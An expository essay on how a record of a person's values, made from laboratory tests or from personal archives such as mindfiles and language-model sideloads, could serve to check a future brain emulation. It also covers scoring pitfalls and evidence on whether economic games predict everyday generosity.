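# Personal Records as Supplements to Laboratory Measures of a Person's Values

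## Why an emulation test needs a record of the person's values

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular person's brain and, if it succeeds, the person's behavior. People who hope for such a model usually want it to have the person's memories and values. No emulation of a human exists. If engineers ever build one, they will have to check whether it has the person's values, which requires knowing what those values were. A value baseline is a record of what someone values, made before the brain scan so that examiners can compare the emulation with it. It is open to dispute whether the baseline should consist of standard psychological tests, traces of the person's life such as letters and messages, or a mixture of these.

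Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original system for the same inputs, whatever happens inside it. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a model that is only a simulation is a language model (a program that learns from text how to produce more of it) trained on someone's diary. It can pick up the diarist's style and opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

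The distinction matters because much of the evidence about personal records comes from language-model twins, which are language models given data about one person and instructed to answer or choose as that person would. A twin is a simulation in the sense just given. Researchers can learn something from its successes and failures about how much information about a person a record contains, but very little about whether an emulation of that person would work.

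Zanichelli and colleagues describe emulation as recording the brain's activity in life, mapping its wiring, and building a model from both. The mapping destroys the brain. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, remove it, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometers thick, and image each slice. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses, the connections between neurons, is about one cubic millimeter of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. Researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The Allen Institute's *How Far Are We from a Human Brain Simulation*, published in May 2026, puts a human emulation a few decades away. So far, scientists have basic models of nearly all the neurons of a worm and of a fruit fly.

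A newer project uses some of the same terms but has a different aim. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford University plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The article also reports that questions remain about the project's usefulness and feasibility. Functional MRI, one of the two imaging methods, cannot resolve single neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues judge it too coarse for emulation.

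### Why the record has to come before the scan

Because the mapping destroys the brain, examiners cannot put the same questions to the original person and the emulation afterward. They will have only evidence of the person's values from before the mapping. The emulation's own testimony would be worth hearing, but if a faulty reconstruction made it less generous than the person had been and also blurred its memories of past generosity, it might sincerely say that it had always been like this. Friends and relatives could contradict it, but only from memory and only about the part of the person's life that they saw.

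Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that manual checks of a reconstructed fruit-fly larva brain suggested that the reconstruction had missed some synaptic connections. They argue that similar omissions in a human brain could erase or distort memories. They also note that some biological processes may affect behavior in ways that are very hard to detect without a specific test. A shift in values could be one of these effects. An emulation might talk fluently, recognize its family and solve puzzles as quickly as before, yet weigh honesty against loyalty differently.

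At a workshop in April 2018, Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, raised the need for measurements taken before a person's brain is preserved. According to the summary of his talk in *From Brain Preservation to Reconstruction* (Wiley, 2018), Koene asked how anyone would know that an emulation had reproduced an individual's mind. He proposed looking for a "neural fingerprint", an objective measurement of brain structure or function that identifies one individual. He added that checks on neurons and circuits might not be enough. Examiners might also want, or require, psychological validation, in which they compare the emulation's behavior with the results of similar behavioral tests from before the preservation. Since no model is perfect, he also asked how much deviation they should tolerate. In Wiley's summary, Koene names no particular tests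 and sets no tolerance.

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the real person's, and they would measure it by comparing profiles of scores across a battery of standardized tests. Some tests measure how often the network's neurons fire, how much the intervals between firings vary, and how closely the neurons fire in step. Others measure behavior, using mazes, mental rotation, memory for a sequence of letters, naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color, retelling a story, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. They would add personal tests, such as the recall of specific memories or skill in the person's own profession. Because the aim is to match the person's scores rather than to score high, the emulation of someone with dyslexia should have trouble reading too.

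Most of this battery measures what a person can do. The parts closest to measuring what a person cares about are tests of prosocial behavior, mentioned in passing, and two questionnaires on mystical and spiritual experience. Checking values in particular would require adding a lot to the battery.

Linssen and Koene do not present the battery as finished. They write that no canonical set of tests exists for either network dynamics or behavior. It is unclear which tests are indispensable, which are redundant, and what score would be good enough. They consider passing even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient to establish fidelity. They also expect that uploading itself may change a person's desires and goals. Zanichelli and colleagues name the lack of standardized evaluation criteria as one of the field's main challenges. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), which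 compares 12 landmark neural simulations, finds that they model connections well but that validation of their behavior is limited.

### Tests of values and records of a life

The obvious addition is a laboratory battery for values, a fixed set of questionnaires, moral dilemmas and economic games given under standard conditions. In a value questionnaire, people rate how important goals such as security, tradition or helping others are to them, or how much they agree with statements about right and wrong. This measures the priorities that people are able and willing to report. A moral dilemma is a case in which every option has a moral cost, such as whether to turn a runaway trolley toward one person to save five, and the answer indicates which consideration the person puts first. In an economic game, people divide or risk money under set rules. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum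 and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. This measures generosity when the stranger cannot retaliate.

A battery like this takes a few hours of a person's life. The rest of their life also leaves records, which are evidence of the person's values in different ways.

Diaries, letters, essays and public posts contain the person's reasons and principles in their own words, and show which subjects they returned to without prompting. But most were written for an audience the writer may have wanted to please. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each writer would. Private messages are closer to a record of conduct because they show how someone treated particular people, including whom they helped, how their quarrels ended and whether they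 apologized. A stranger who reads the messages later will often lack context that both correspondents had.

Spending and location data show what a person gave up money and time for, such as a monthly donation or a weekly drive to a parent's nursing home, but not why. A lifelog is a more or less continuous recording of daily life by a wearable camera, microphone or other sensor. It can capture small acts that nobody would write down or remember, along with many hours in which nothing of moral interest happens. Interviews are more compact, and the interviewer can ask for reasons. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used two-hour interviews that ranged from the participant's life story to opinions on race and policing. An interview yields the person's own account, which may contain errors of memory and self-flattery. Some people gather all these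 materials into a mindfile, an archive of one person's writings, recordings and answers that software can later use to model the person.

Letters, messages, purchases and lifelogs are naturalistic records, which the person produced in ordinary life and not for a test. An interview transcript is an elicited record, which the person produced in answer to questions. Someone else chose the topics of an elicited record, so it can cover matters the person would never have brought up, but the person knew that someone was asking. A naturalistic record is free of the questioner's influence, but it covers only what happened to come up in the person's life. Someone who never had the chance to take a bribe, for example, leaves no record of refusing one. A record can also be partly both kinds, as when someone keeps a diary for the sake of a future emulation.

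Records and tests can be compared on coverage and control. Coverage is the share of a person's real decisions, and of the situations that call on their values, that a record contains. Control is the power to fix or vary the circumstances of a choice, so that an observer can identify its cause. A bank statement that shows $50 going to a food bank every month for ten years covers 120 real payments of the person's own money. But it doesn't show whether the person cared about hunger, wanted a tax deduction, or had set up the standing order at a spouse's request and forgotten it. An experimenter running a dictator game can rule out the tax deduction and the spouse's request, and can change one condition at a time, such as whether anyone will learn of the gift, to find out what the generosity depends on. However, the game covers only one kind of decision, usually for a small stake, on one afternoon.

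Control can be defined fairly exactly because an experimenter can list what varied and what stayed the same. Coverage is harder to measure because nobody has a count of all the situations in a life that involve a person's values. Any statement about the share that a record contains is therefore a rough judgment.

### How to score a match

People do not give the same answers every time, and a fair test of an emulation or a twin has to allow for that. Retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when someone asks again later. Park and colleagues had their participants take the whole set of surveys and games twice, two weeks apart. On questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and behavior, people repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The twins that Park and colleagues built from the interviews gave the participant's answer 68.85%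 of the time. Dividing the twin's accuracy by the person's own retest consistency gives the normalized accuracy:

normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy ÷ retest consistency = 68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85

A value of 1.0 would mean that the twin predicts people as well as their own earlier answers do. The measure is one answer to Koene's question about tolerance, because it doesn't require the copy to be more consistent than the original was. However, it can be very misleading on its own.

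Suppose that 80 out of 100 people answer yes to a question, and that people repeat their own answers 90% of the time. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right about 80 people, so its normalized accuracy is 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or 0.89. That score could be mistaken for a close likeness, even though the model uses no information about any individual and is wrong about all 20 people who hold the less common view.

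The remedy is to report the majority baseline next to the score. This baseline is the accuracy of predicting that every person will give the most common answer. In the example it is 80%, or 0.89 after normalizing, so the model's gain over it is zero. A twin that was right about 86% of people would get a nearly perfect score of 0.96 while covering only six of the ten percentage points between the baseline and people's own consistency. The normalized score can also exceed 1.0. If people's changed answers are random slips, a predictor that knew each person's usual answer would be right about 95% of the time in this example. That is higher than the 90% agreement between people's two sittings, because slips in either sitting lower that agreement.

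Something similar has happened with real data. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalyzed predictions for people who had answered the same questions twice. On a 100-point accuracy scale, people matched their own earlier answers at 81.63. A language model given a description of each person scored 72.65, or 89% of that human score. Predicting the average answer to each question for everybody scored 75.56, or 92.6% of the human score. This method is the counterpart of the majority baseline for numerical answers. Random guessing can also score fairly high. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) scored accuracy by how far a prediction was from the real answer as a share of the scale, and random answers earned 0.629 out of 1.

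Correlation across people tests more directly for knowledge of individuals. For a single question, it measures whether the participants for whom the model predicted higher answers did in fact answer higher. If a model predicts yes for everyone, its predictions have no variation to correlate, and Peng and colleagues count the correlation as zero. It is easier to score well on correlation across questions within one person. Nearly everybody agrees more with "parents should care for their children" than with "cheating is fine if nobody notices", so a model that predicts only from the popularity of each statement will track almost anyone's pattern of answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports both figures, and the correlation across people is consistently lower.

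Correlation does not replace accuracy, however. Peng and colleagues give the case of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. An emulation needs to get the level right as well as the order, since one that would give away a third of its income is a poor copy of a person who would give away a tenth. A model that places everyone near the middle can also have a small average error while missing the people who are unusual, so Di Cursi and colleagues score people with very low and very high trait scores separately.

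An examiner with only one emulation cannot compute correlations across people, but can still apply the logic of the majority baseline, which is that agreement with the person's earlier answers is most informative on questions where the person departed from what most people say. A good value baseline therefore needs to contain such departures, and people disagree about where to look for them. Some hold that a full enough personal archive can capture a person's values by itself. Others regard everyday conduct as the best evidence, because people act there for their own reasons and bear the consequences. Still others would put controlled tests first, because an observer who doesn't control the circumstances cannot tell which value, if any, an act expressed.

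## The case that a full personal archive can capture a person's values

People express their values throughout their lives, in what they praise, pay for, put off and apologize for. One can argue that a large record of all this must contain the evidence needed to infer those values. How large it has to be depends on how much people differ. *Guardian Angels* (Branwen, 2026), a proposal for language models that each act for one person, estimates that the major differences between people in personality and moral values amount to perhaps kilobits of information. A kilobit is the information in 1,000 independent yes-or-no answers, each equally likely to be yes or no.

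Branwen offers no calculation for this estimate. If it is roughly right, a modest archive would be enough, provided it had the right contents. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people already reproduces much of what they have in common, so the archive would only have to show how one person differs from the others. Most of the work by proponents of this view has gone into deciding what the archive should contain.

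### Thousands of questions about imagined futures

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge has written software for recording aspects of personality since the 1980s. Bainbridge (2006) contrasts charting the connections in a person's brain with what he calls the behavioral approach, which records the person's words, actions, bodily reactions and other observable characteristics. He expected brain charting to take several decades to mature and suspected it would be of little use before then, because interpreting any one connection may require modeling all the others. A behavioral record can start out rough and improve. People can make one long before anyone knows how to turn it into a working model, and a value baseline needs only the recording.

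Bainbridge's main tool is the very long questionnaire. He put an open-ended question about the world a century from now into Survey 2000, an online survey supported by the National Geographic Society. About 20,000 people responded, and Bainbridge extracted 2,000 distinct predictions from their answers. He used these as the items in a questionnaire called The Year 2100, which asks people to rate how good each prediction would be if it came true and how likely it is.

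The two ratings separate what someone wants from what they expect. If one prediction were that nobody will eat meat, a vegetarian who has given up hope would rate it good and unlikely, while a cattle farmer who fears for the business might rate it bad and likely. From all the ratings, Bainbridge's software can measure a person's optimism in 20 areas of life and assemble a private utopia from the predictions the person considers wonderful but unlikely. Few people's letters or bank statements would reveal their views on most of these 2,000 subjects.

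By 2006 there were ten more questionnaires of the same kind, covering agreement with statements of belief, tastes in food, preferred actions, word associations and more. They bring the total to 22,000 items and 44,000 responses. Two of them, Self and Self II, also measure values directly. Bainbridge explains that people rate a long list of personal traits in these, first for how good or bad each trait is and then for how well it describes them. Someone who rates patience as very good but as a poor description of themselves has recorded both a value and a failure to live up to it. Another program, then in development, would have people rate 4,000 standard events and 1,000 episodes from their own lives on 20 emotions each, adding 100,000 responses.

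Bainbridge imagined a visit of several days to a special center, then months of further questionnaires at home and perhaps a yearly check-up. He does not give a completion time in hours, but at five seconds per response, the 44,000 responses would take about 61 hours and the emotion ratings another 139.

He also warns against recording only the broad dimensions on which all people vary, because that would miss what makes one person distinctive. Items taken from the thoughts of 20,000 people are more likely than a standard scale of 20 or 30 questions to show where a person departs from common opinion.

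However, people rate each item separately, so they can approve of everything. A person can rate both perfect privacy and an end to all crime as very good without indicating which they would give up for the other. Bainbridge's plans partly addressed this problem. Technicians at the center would observe people's behavior under varied conditions, and Bainbridge imagined video games that would present challenging situations and record what the player did. One of his 1986 programs was a simple two-player game modeled on experiments about cooperation and hostility, but in 2006 games designed for personality capture were still only an idea.

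### Mindfiles without mindware

Bainbridge presented this work at a workshop of Terasem, a transhumanist movement that the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt founded. According to the Terasem hypothesis, future software called mindware could turn a sufficiently detailed mindfile into a conscious analog of the person, and that analog could later live in a biological or artificial body.

Rothblatt set up two free websites, CyBeRev and later LifeNaut, where people could build mindfiles. Ruben Novoa, a neuroradiologist and Terasem officer, describes their contents in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025). Users keep a diary, upload photos and videos with notes, and fill in Bainbridge's questionnaires. Novoa considers short clips of everyday behavior, moods and gestures more useful than holiday footage. He would also include contributions from family, friends and colleagues, as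 well as social media posts, which often show an idealized person but also contain real interactions with other people. In his experience, a strong mindfile takes about five years at 20 minutes a day, or roughly 600 hours.

Rothblatt described the project in 2012 as an experiment that would run for decades. Expert psychologists would assess a person's mind by reviewing the person's digitized interactions, then interview software that draws on those interactions and compare the two assessments. Psychologists are a sensible choice for judging personality, but the comparison could easily miss a value that the record never captured. If the judges know the person only through the record, and the software draws on the same record, that value will be missing from both assessments.

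The experiment cannot have reached its final stage because, as Novoa writes, no true mindware exists. He suggests combining a language model with ACT-R, an older program that represents human thought as explicit rules and memories. Meanwhile, the collection of personal records continues. In 2024 Terasem's developers merged CyBeRev into LifeNaut, which now hosts expanded versions of the questionnaires. Bainbridge has a new article in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2026) that includes a section on creating more questionnaires.

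### Building a model from ranked facts

In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) put a person's archive into an ordinary commercial language model, rather than waiting for mindware, and have the person correct the result. Alexey Turchin, a longtime advocate of life extension, had earlier written about a different route to digital immortality, in which a future superintelligence would reconstruct a person's mind from the traces they left. He advised people to start by saving the facts about themselves that were predictive, valuable and unique. Sideloading applies similar advice to models that exist now. The name comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, whose hero expects to die and wants a model of himself to help his son.

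The work begins with a list of at least 100 facts about oneself, preferably 500, ranked by how well they predict behavior. Age, birthplace and native language rank high. The name of a literature teacher ranks low because it affects behavior only if someone asks for it, and a forgotten phone number predicts nothing.

Core facts, which affect everyday behavior, go into the prompt, the text that a language model processes in full before every reply. Long-term memories go into a separate file that the software searches, so that only passages matching a question reach the model. Historical facts are past events that the person often no longer remembers, and Turchin and Sitelew use them only to find new core facts. They keep the categories apart because the prompt influences every answer. If a chance memory of a school trip gets into the prompt, the trip will keep coming up in the model's answers,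 and a missing core fact may make every answer slightly wrong. A person's deepest commitments would presumably belong among the core facts, though the method depends on the person recognizing them and writing them down.

A style file holds chat logs so the model can imitate how the person talks. Turchin and Sitelew also recommend automatic writing, in which people write down their thoughts as they come and try not to censor them. About 30 general rules, the same for everyone, explain how to use this material and instruct the model to write out the person's thoughts and actions as well as their words. The rules also describe a setting, ideally a normal day on which a friend calls. When Turchin told the model that it had just been resurrected, the drama of the situation overwhelmed the personality.

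The person then tests the model with typical and random questions and corrects it. If it gets a fact wrong, they add facts. If it sounds wrong, they add examples of style or a rule such as "be less rude". If the answers lose their structure, they revise the general rules, and they may also restart the model or switch to another one. Bainbridge proposed a similar cycle in 2006, in which researchers would capture part of a personality, emulate it, evaluate the emulation and use the results to improve the capture.

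Turchin tried the method on himself. His file of facts came to about 300,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes), and his memory file, mostly diaries from the past 15 years, came to about 800,000. After about a month of work, he estimated that the model got 70% of the facts about his life right, captured 20% of his "vibe" (his style and personality), and was near zero at producing original ideas he might have had. He also estimated that the files held 10% of the memories he could put into words, since he had about 1,000 pages and assumed a full set would run to about 10,000, based on the length of famous memoirs such as Casanova's.

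All these scores are Turchin's own. For vibe, he read answers and judged each one as "me" or "not me", and he showed samples to two friends. He writes that his ability to judge this weakens quickly with use. He also noticed a danger that he would learn from the model, so that its way of talking would start to sound like his own. The 20% is therefore a candid impression from the person best placed to form one, but it can't be compared with another project's figure.

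Turchin's list of failures is more informative about values than his scores are. The model portrayed him as more aggressive and vulgar than he is, and invented memories of vulgar acts. He attributes this to stereotypes about men of his age and nationality outweighing the details in his file. The model often failed to follow subtle instructions such as "be more gentle", and on complex questions it tended to drop the character and answer like an ordinary AI assistant. These observations date from 2024, and Turchin reports that such failures became rarer even during that year. They are still a problem for anyone who wants to model values, because vulgarity and gentleness are closely related to moral character and hard moral choices are complex questions.

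Turchin and Sitelew suggest that sideloads could help with emulation. If technicians someday restore a person from a preserved brain and some memories are missing or confused, they could use a sideload made during the person's life as a reference, or even as the deciding evidence. The sideload would have to last for decades. Sitelew looked into 25 earlier projects of this kind, the oldest from 2010. All six open-source projects survived at least as data, but he judged 12 of the other 19 to be already lost or likely to disappear with their creators. A plain text file that any future model can read is clearly more likely to last than a model that depends on one company's service.

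### When the person can no longer correct the model

In January 2026, Turchin began a sideload of Igor Kiriluk, a Russian scientist and transhumanist who died suddenly in 2022. The archive was about 4,000 pages, or three million tokens, and included some 2,000 pages of private communications and 1,300 pages of scientific publications, along with recordings, photos and memories that his mother provided. Kiriluk never kept diaries, so the archive has what he wrote to and for other people, but very little of his private thoughts.

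The model is much more elaborate than the one Turchin had made of himself. Each reply takes about 25 steps. The software first loads its memory of earlier conversations, a list of established facts and the relevant parts of the archive. It then generates a description of the current situation, an inner voice, an emotional state and a decision on whether to answer normally, answer reluctantly or change the subject. Anthropic's Claude plans the reply, Google's Gemini drafts it, and Claude edits the draft. Turchin settled on this arrangement by trial and error, because Claude alone wrote too neatly and Gemini alone drifted out of character.

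Kiriluk's closest friend wrote that the model conveyed his style, slang and interests very accurately. A few other close friends recognized him in it. Others reacted badly, mostly because of their beliefs about consciousness or their Christian faith. The model often forgets things and keeps returning to his unfinished doctorate, and somebody has to correct errors by hand every day.

The friend had known Kiriluk well, so his opinion carries weight, but he also knew he was reading a model and had wanted it to exist. He praised how it talked and what it talked about, and did not comment on whether it would make Kiriluk's decisions. Some of what shapes the model's replies does not come from Kiriluk's archive. The software picks certain moods and bodily sensations by weighted chance, with a waiting period so that none recurs too often. This makes the conversation less repetitive, but a mood can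 also affect a choice.

Early on, when people told the model that an article of Kiriluk's had come out months ago, its reply acknowledged this, but its later replies still included plans to finish the article. To solve this, Turchin added the list of established facts, which the software updates after every conversation and loads before the archive. The same problem can arise with values, because an archive that spans 30 years will hold outdated convictions as well as outdated plans. A man may defend the death penalty in letters from his twenties and never mention it again after changing his mind. A model built from the letters could easily express the opinion he had dropped, and only someone who knew him later could correct it.

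Bainbridge has come to put more weight on the people around a person. In an article that Terasem published in 2025, he argues that humans are a social species and that a preserved personality needs data about the people around it, including how they saw one another. His example is his own family, starting from a wedding in 1939. The example also shows that the people around someone can be wrong. The family had imagined that one of their houses, Bailiwick, was named after the circus owner James Bailey, but a local historian later shared a manuscript that traced the name to Benoni Baley, who built the house in 1743.

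### Recording more or asking better questions

Proponents disagree about whether to collect as much as possible or to ask for what is missing. Terasem's method accumulates material over years but also includes thousands of set questions. Turchin and Sitelew are skeptical of recording one's life around the clock. They write that the most important events happened long ago, in private or inside the person's head, where a microphone could not have recorded them. People who write facts down themselves also do much of the sorting in advance. Turchin and Sitelew still think it wise to record conversations for future software to use.

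Branwen thinks a passive record soon stops being informative because daily life is so predictable. People spend little time doing unusual things, and even less answering strange hypothetical questions or examining their own preferences. He would start a model on existing records and then have it ask questions.

When data arrive at random, error typically shrinks with the square root of the amount, so halving it takes four times as much data. Well-chosen questions can reduce error much faster. Suppose an interviewer wants to know the largest share of their income that someone would give up to save a stranger's life. The interviewer first asks whether they would give half. If they say no, the next question is whether they would give a quarter, and each further answer again halves the remaining range. Seven answers narrow it to less than one percentage point, while a lifetime of bank statements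 may never show this. The calculation assumes that the person answers consistently, and one early mistake would put all the later questions in the wrong range.

Branwen proposes finding the right questions by training several models on one person's archive and looking for places where their predictions of what the person would say differ. The person answers those questions, every model trains on the answers, and a new model periodically replaces the worst predictor. He already uses a simpler version, in which a language model reads a text, generates many questions for the text's author, writes several possible answers to each, and picks the question it rates most interesting. He finds the questions demanding enough that he often needs a break after answering one.

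This procedure should be good at finding value conflicts, since the models ought to disagree when the archive leaves a conflict unresolved. But if all the models share a stereotype, like the one that made Turchin's sideload vulgar, they will agree on the wrong answer and the question will never come up.

Branwen and Turchin also differ on what a model has to get right. Turchin counts facts about the past among his main measures, while Branwen thinks a person's identity consists of personality, values and preferences, and that autobiographical memories are not essential to it. Branwen also doubts that a prompt is enough, because he found that chatbots write poorly in his style even when given 100,000 tokens of his work. He would retrain the model as new material comes in. Turchin prefers prompts because a person can read them, correct them easily and move them to a better model. In summer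 2026 Branwen was exploring a first prototype that would use about a gigabyte of his text, including more than a million chat messages, but he has given no results.

### Whether a good likeness makes the same choices

A woman's letters might show that she values honesty and would do almost anything for her friends. If a friend asked her for a glowing reference for a job he cannot do, one model built from her archive might write it and another might refuse, even if both recalled how she met him and answered in her dry, affectionate tone. The two models would score the same on Turchin's measure of facts, and might score the same on his measure of vibe. If no friend ever asked her for such a thing, her letters may not show what she would do either.

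Readers can also find a likeness convincing when it is wrong. Turchin and Sitelew cite an experiment in which researchers trained the language model GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works. Experts could tell his real answers from the generated ones more often than chance, but ordinary readers could not. A few friends usually judge a personal sideload, and they may know well how the person talks but never have seen them make a hard choice.

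Turchin and Sitelew say an ideal sideload would have the person's goals and priorities, and would make the same decision as the person when the stakes are high, such as whether to emigrate from a country that has begun a large-scale invasion of its neighbor. But they report no score for either requirement.

The contents of an archive may make the problem worse, because people leave out the episodes that most strained their values. Novoa writes that omitting painful experiences from a mindfile might distort the reconstructed personality, while including them may expose sensitive details. He leaves the decision to each person. A man who once betrayed a business partner, regretted it and has been scrupulous ever since might well keep the whole story out of his file. The model would then reproduce his scruples without any record of the event that explains how strict they are.

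Defenders of archives can reasonably reply that a living person can correct the model on exactly these points. The woman in the example can put the request for a reference to her sideload, see it agree, and tell it that she would refuse but would help her friend look for another job. She can then try a harder case, in which the friend will lose his home without the job. Branwen compares his proposal to DAgger, a method for training a machine to imitate an expert. The machine first learns from recordings of the expert, then acts by itself while the expert indicates what they would have done in the situations it gets into. It trains on those answers and repeats the process, so the expert's effort goes into the cases that the recordings failed to cover. The timing also works for a value baseline, since the person is alive and available before the scan. Kiriluk was not available to correct his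 model, and his friends and his mother can only guess at what he would have changed.

People who correct the model may, however, approve the answers they wish they would give. Branwen does not regard this as a fault, because his guardian angel is meant to produce output that makes its owner think "that is what I would have said—but better". That could make an excellent assistant, but an examiner checking whether an emulation is as stingy or as quick to forgive as the original needs a record that includes the person's faults. Long sessions with the model may also change the person. Besides the drift in style that Turchin noticed, he and Sitelew cite research in which talking with chatbots gave people false memories. People can avoid some of this by writing down their own decision before they see the model's.

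None of Bainbridge, Terasem, Turchin and Sitelew, or Branwen reports how well a corrected model predicts a person's choices when that person's values conflict. Measuring this would require testing the model on conflicts that weren't used to correct it, and comparing its score with the person's own retest consistency and the majority baseline. Branwen does list ways to score a model against its owner, such as how often the owner endorses its answers and how heavily the owner edits its drafts. Endorsement is a weaker test than prediction, because a well-argued answer in the owner's own voice may persuade them to agree with it.

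If the reply succeeds, it will be because the person has decided many set cases chosen to expose conflicts among their values. An archive that includes those decisions contains something very much like a laboratory battery fitted to one person. The decisions are still about imagined cases, so the woman doesn't lose a friend by refusing the reference.

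## The case that everyday conduct is better evidence than test answers

People who regard everyday conduct as the best evidence of values put great weight on what a person stands to lose by acting on them. Refusing a real friend a reference, for example, can end the friendship. Almost anyone can endorse honesty on a questionnaire, so someone who stays honest even when it means losing money, sleep or a friend's goodwill has given better evidence of valuing honesty.

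Ordinary choices also recur. A good mood may explain why a woman drives her neighbor to dialysis once, but it cannot explain why she does it every Tuesday for six years. The choices people care about most usually involve a spouse, a child, a colleague or a friend, who will remember what they did. In a typical laboratory session, people spend about an hour making decisions about a few dollars and a stranger. This difference would hardly matter if people behaved much the same way outside the laboratory as inside it, and an examiner could then build a value baseline from games. Economists have been testing whether behavior in the two settings matches since about 2000.

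### Why laboratory games may not generalize

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, set out an influential list of reasons for doubt. They start from a simple model in which a person weighs money against conscience:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here U is how much the person gets out of an action a, W is the part that comes from money, and M is the moral benefit or cost. The stakes v affect both parts. M also depends on n, the strength of the social norm against the action, and on s, how closely others are watching. Suppose someone can keep $10 or give away $3 of it. If keeping everything feels as bad as losing $4 when an experimenter is watching, and as bad as losing $1 when nobody is, the same person, with the same values, will give in the laboratory and keep the money at home.

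Some evidence suggests that people are more generous when experimenters can see what they give. In one dictator game that Levitt and List describe, 22 of 48 people gave away at least $3 of their $10. When the experimenters could not tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 did. Levitt and List acknowledge that later experiments cast doubt on this result.

The best example for this view comes from List's work with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers who received a higher price handed over a better card, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent undercover buyers to the dealers' tables at a card show. When a dealer thought the buyer could not have the card graded or was unlikely to come back, paying more hardly improved the quality of the card. The dealers were fair mainly when unfairness could damage their reputation.

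Higher stakes also change behavior. When experimenters raised the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100, the median offer fell from 40% of the money to 20%, although it rose in dollars from $4 to $20. An examiner recording this generosity as a single number would have to decide which figure an emulation should match.

The rules of a game can produce generosity too. In the usual dictator game, giving nothing is the least generous option. When experimenters also let players take money from the other person, players gave very little. In another experiment, many players who would have shared the money paid to avoid playing. The length of a session may also matter. In a field experiment, workers who received an unexpectedly generous wage worked harder than others for a few hours, but not after that.

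Levitt and List also worry that volunteers for experiments are unlike other people. That is a serious problem for anyone studying how markets work, but an examiner who wants a baseline for one particular person can ignore it. Their point about context matters more here, because players bring their own history to a game and the experimenter may not know what they think they are playing. When researchers ran the same games in 15 small societies, the Orma of Kenya recognized one game as a harambee, their local collection for building a school or a road, and gave generously.

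Levitt and List expect a great deal of altruism within families and among close friends, which games between strangers would miss, and they do not conclude that people are more selfish than games suggest. They apply the same caution to data from ordinary life. People who deal with each other repeatedly may be kind out of self-interest, and a record of their kindness will not show whether the motive was self-interest or altruism.

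### Comparing games with conduct in the same people

In 2007, Levitt and List knew of no evidence that people who were generous in the laboratory were also generous outside it. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) looked for such evidence more systematically than earlier researchers, many of whom had compared one game with one kind of behavior. For their study, they recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students in London, for three sessions in one week.

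In the first session, participants filled in a 20-item scale on how often they had done things such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. In the second, they played seven games with stakes of about £10. The games involved eight kinds of decision, including how much to give in a dictator game, how much to entrust to a stranger who might return some of it, and how much to put into a common fund. The third session was a decoy in which participants chose between consumer products, collected £30 in notes and coins, and left. Outside, a research assistant asked each of them for one of five favors, and they had no reason to think this was part of the experiment.

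When the assistant asked people to help carry two boxes downstairs, 88% did, and when he asked to borrow a phone, 70% lent him theirs. Fifty-eight percent gave money to a children's charity, 33% to an environmental charity and 50% to the laboratory's own research fund.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez correlated all eight game decisions with each of the five responses, and with a sixth measure that pooled the three kinds of donation. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce two or three. They considered that correlation, 0.54 between the amount entrusted to a stranger and the donation to the children's charity, probably spurious. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, a summary of the version later published in a journal, reports one significant correlation out of 40, and none after correction for the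 number of tests.

The games were no more closely related to people's past behavior. Three of the eight decisions correlated with the 20-item scale, none of them above 0.2. Yet the decisions correlated fairly well with one another, and two thirds of those correlations were significant. The games therefore measured something consistent about how people play games, but it had little to do with how they behaved outside them, such as whether they lent a stranger their phone.

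However, the experiment was small for this purpose. Each person faced only one of the five situations, so each comparison includes at most 44 to 73 people. At that size, a correlation must reach roughly 0.23 to 0.30 to be significant. Pooling the donations gave a sample of 180 people and lowered the threshold to about 0.15, but there was still no significant correlation. A strong link is unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a weak one.

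The wider literature suggests a weak link between how people play economic games and how they behave in the field. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, in which 39.7% of the reported correlations between games and field behavior were significant and the average correlation was 0.14. They then tried to raise the correlation by making the dictator game more like real life. A few days after playing, participants met a woman collecting for charity in a university square. Their donations to her correlated at 0.21 with giving in the standard game. Replacing the other player with a charity did not raise the correlation. It rose to 0.58 when participants first had to earn the money by typing in strings of characters, and to 0.65 when they also had to hand the donation to a person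 holding a bucket.

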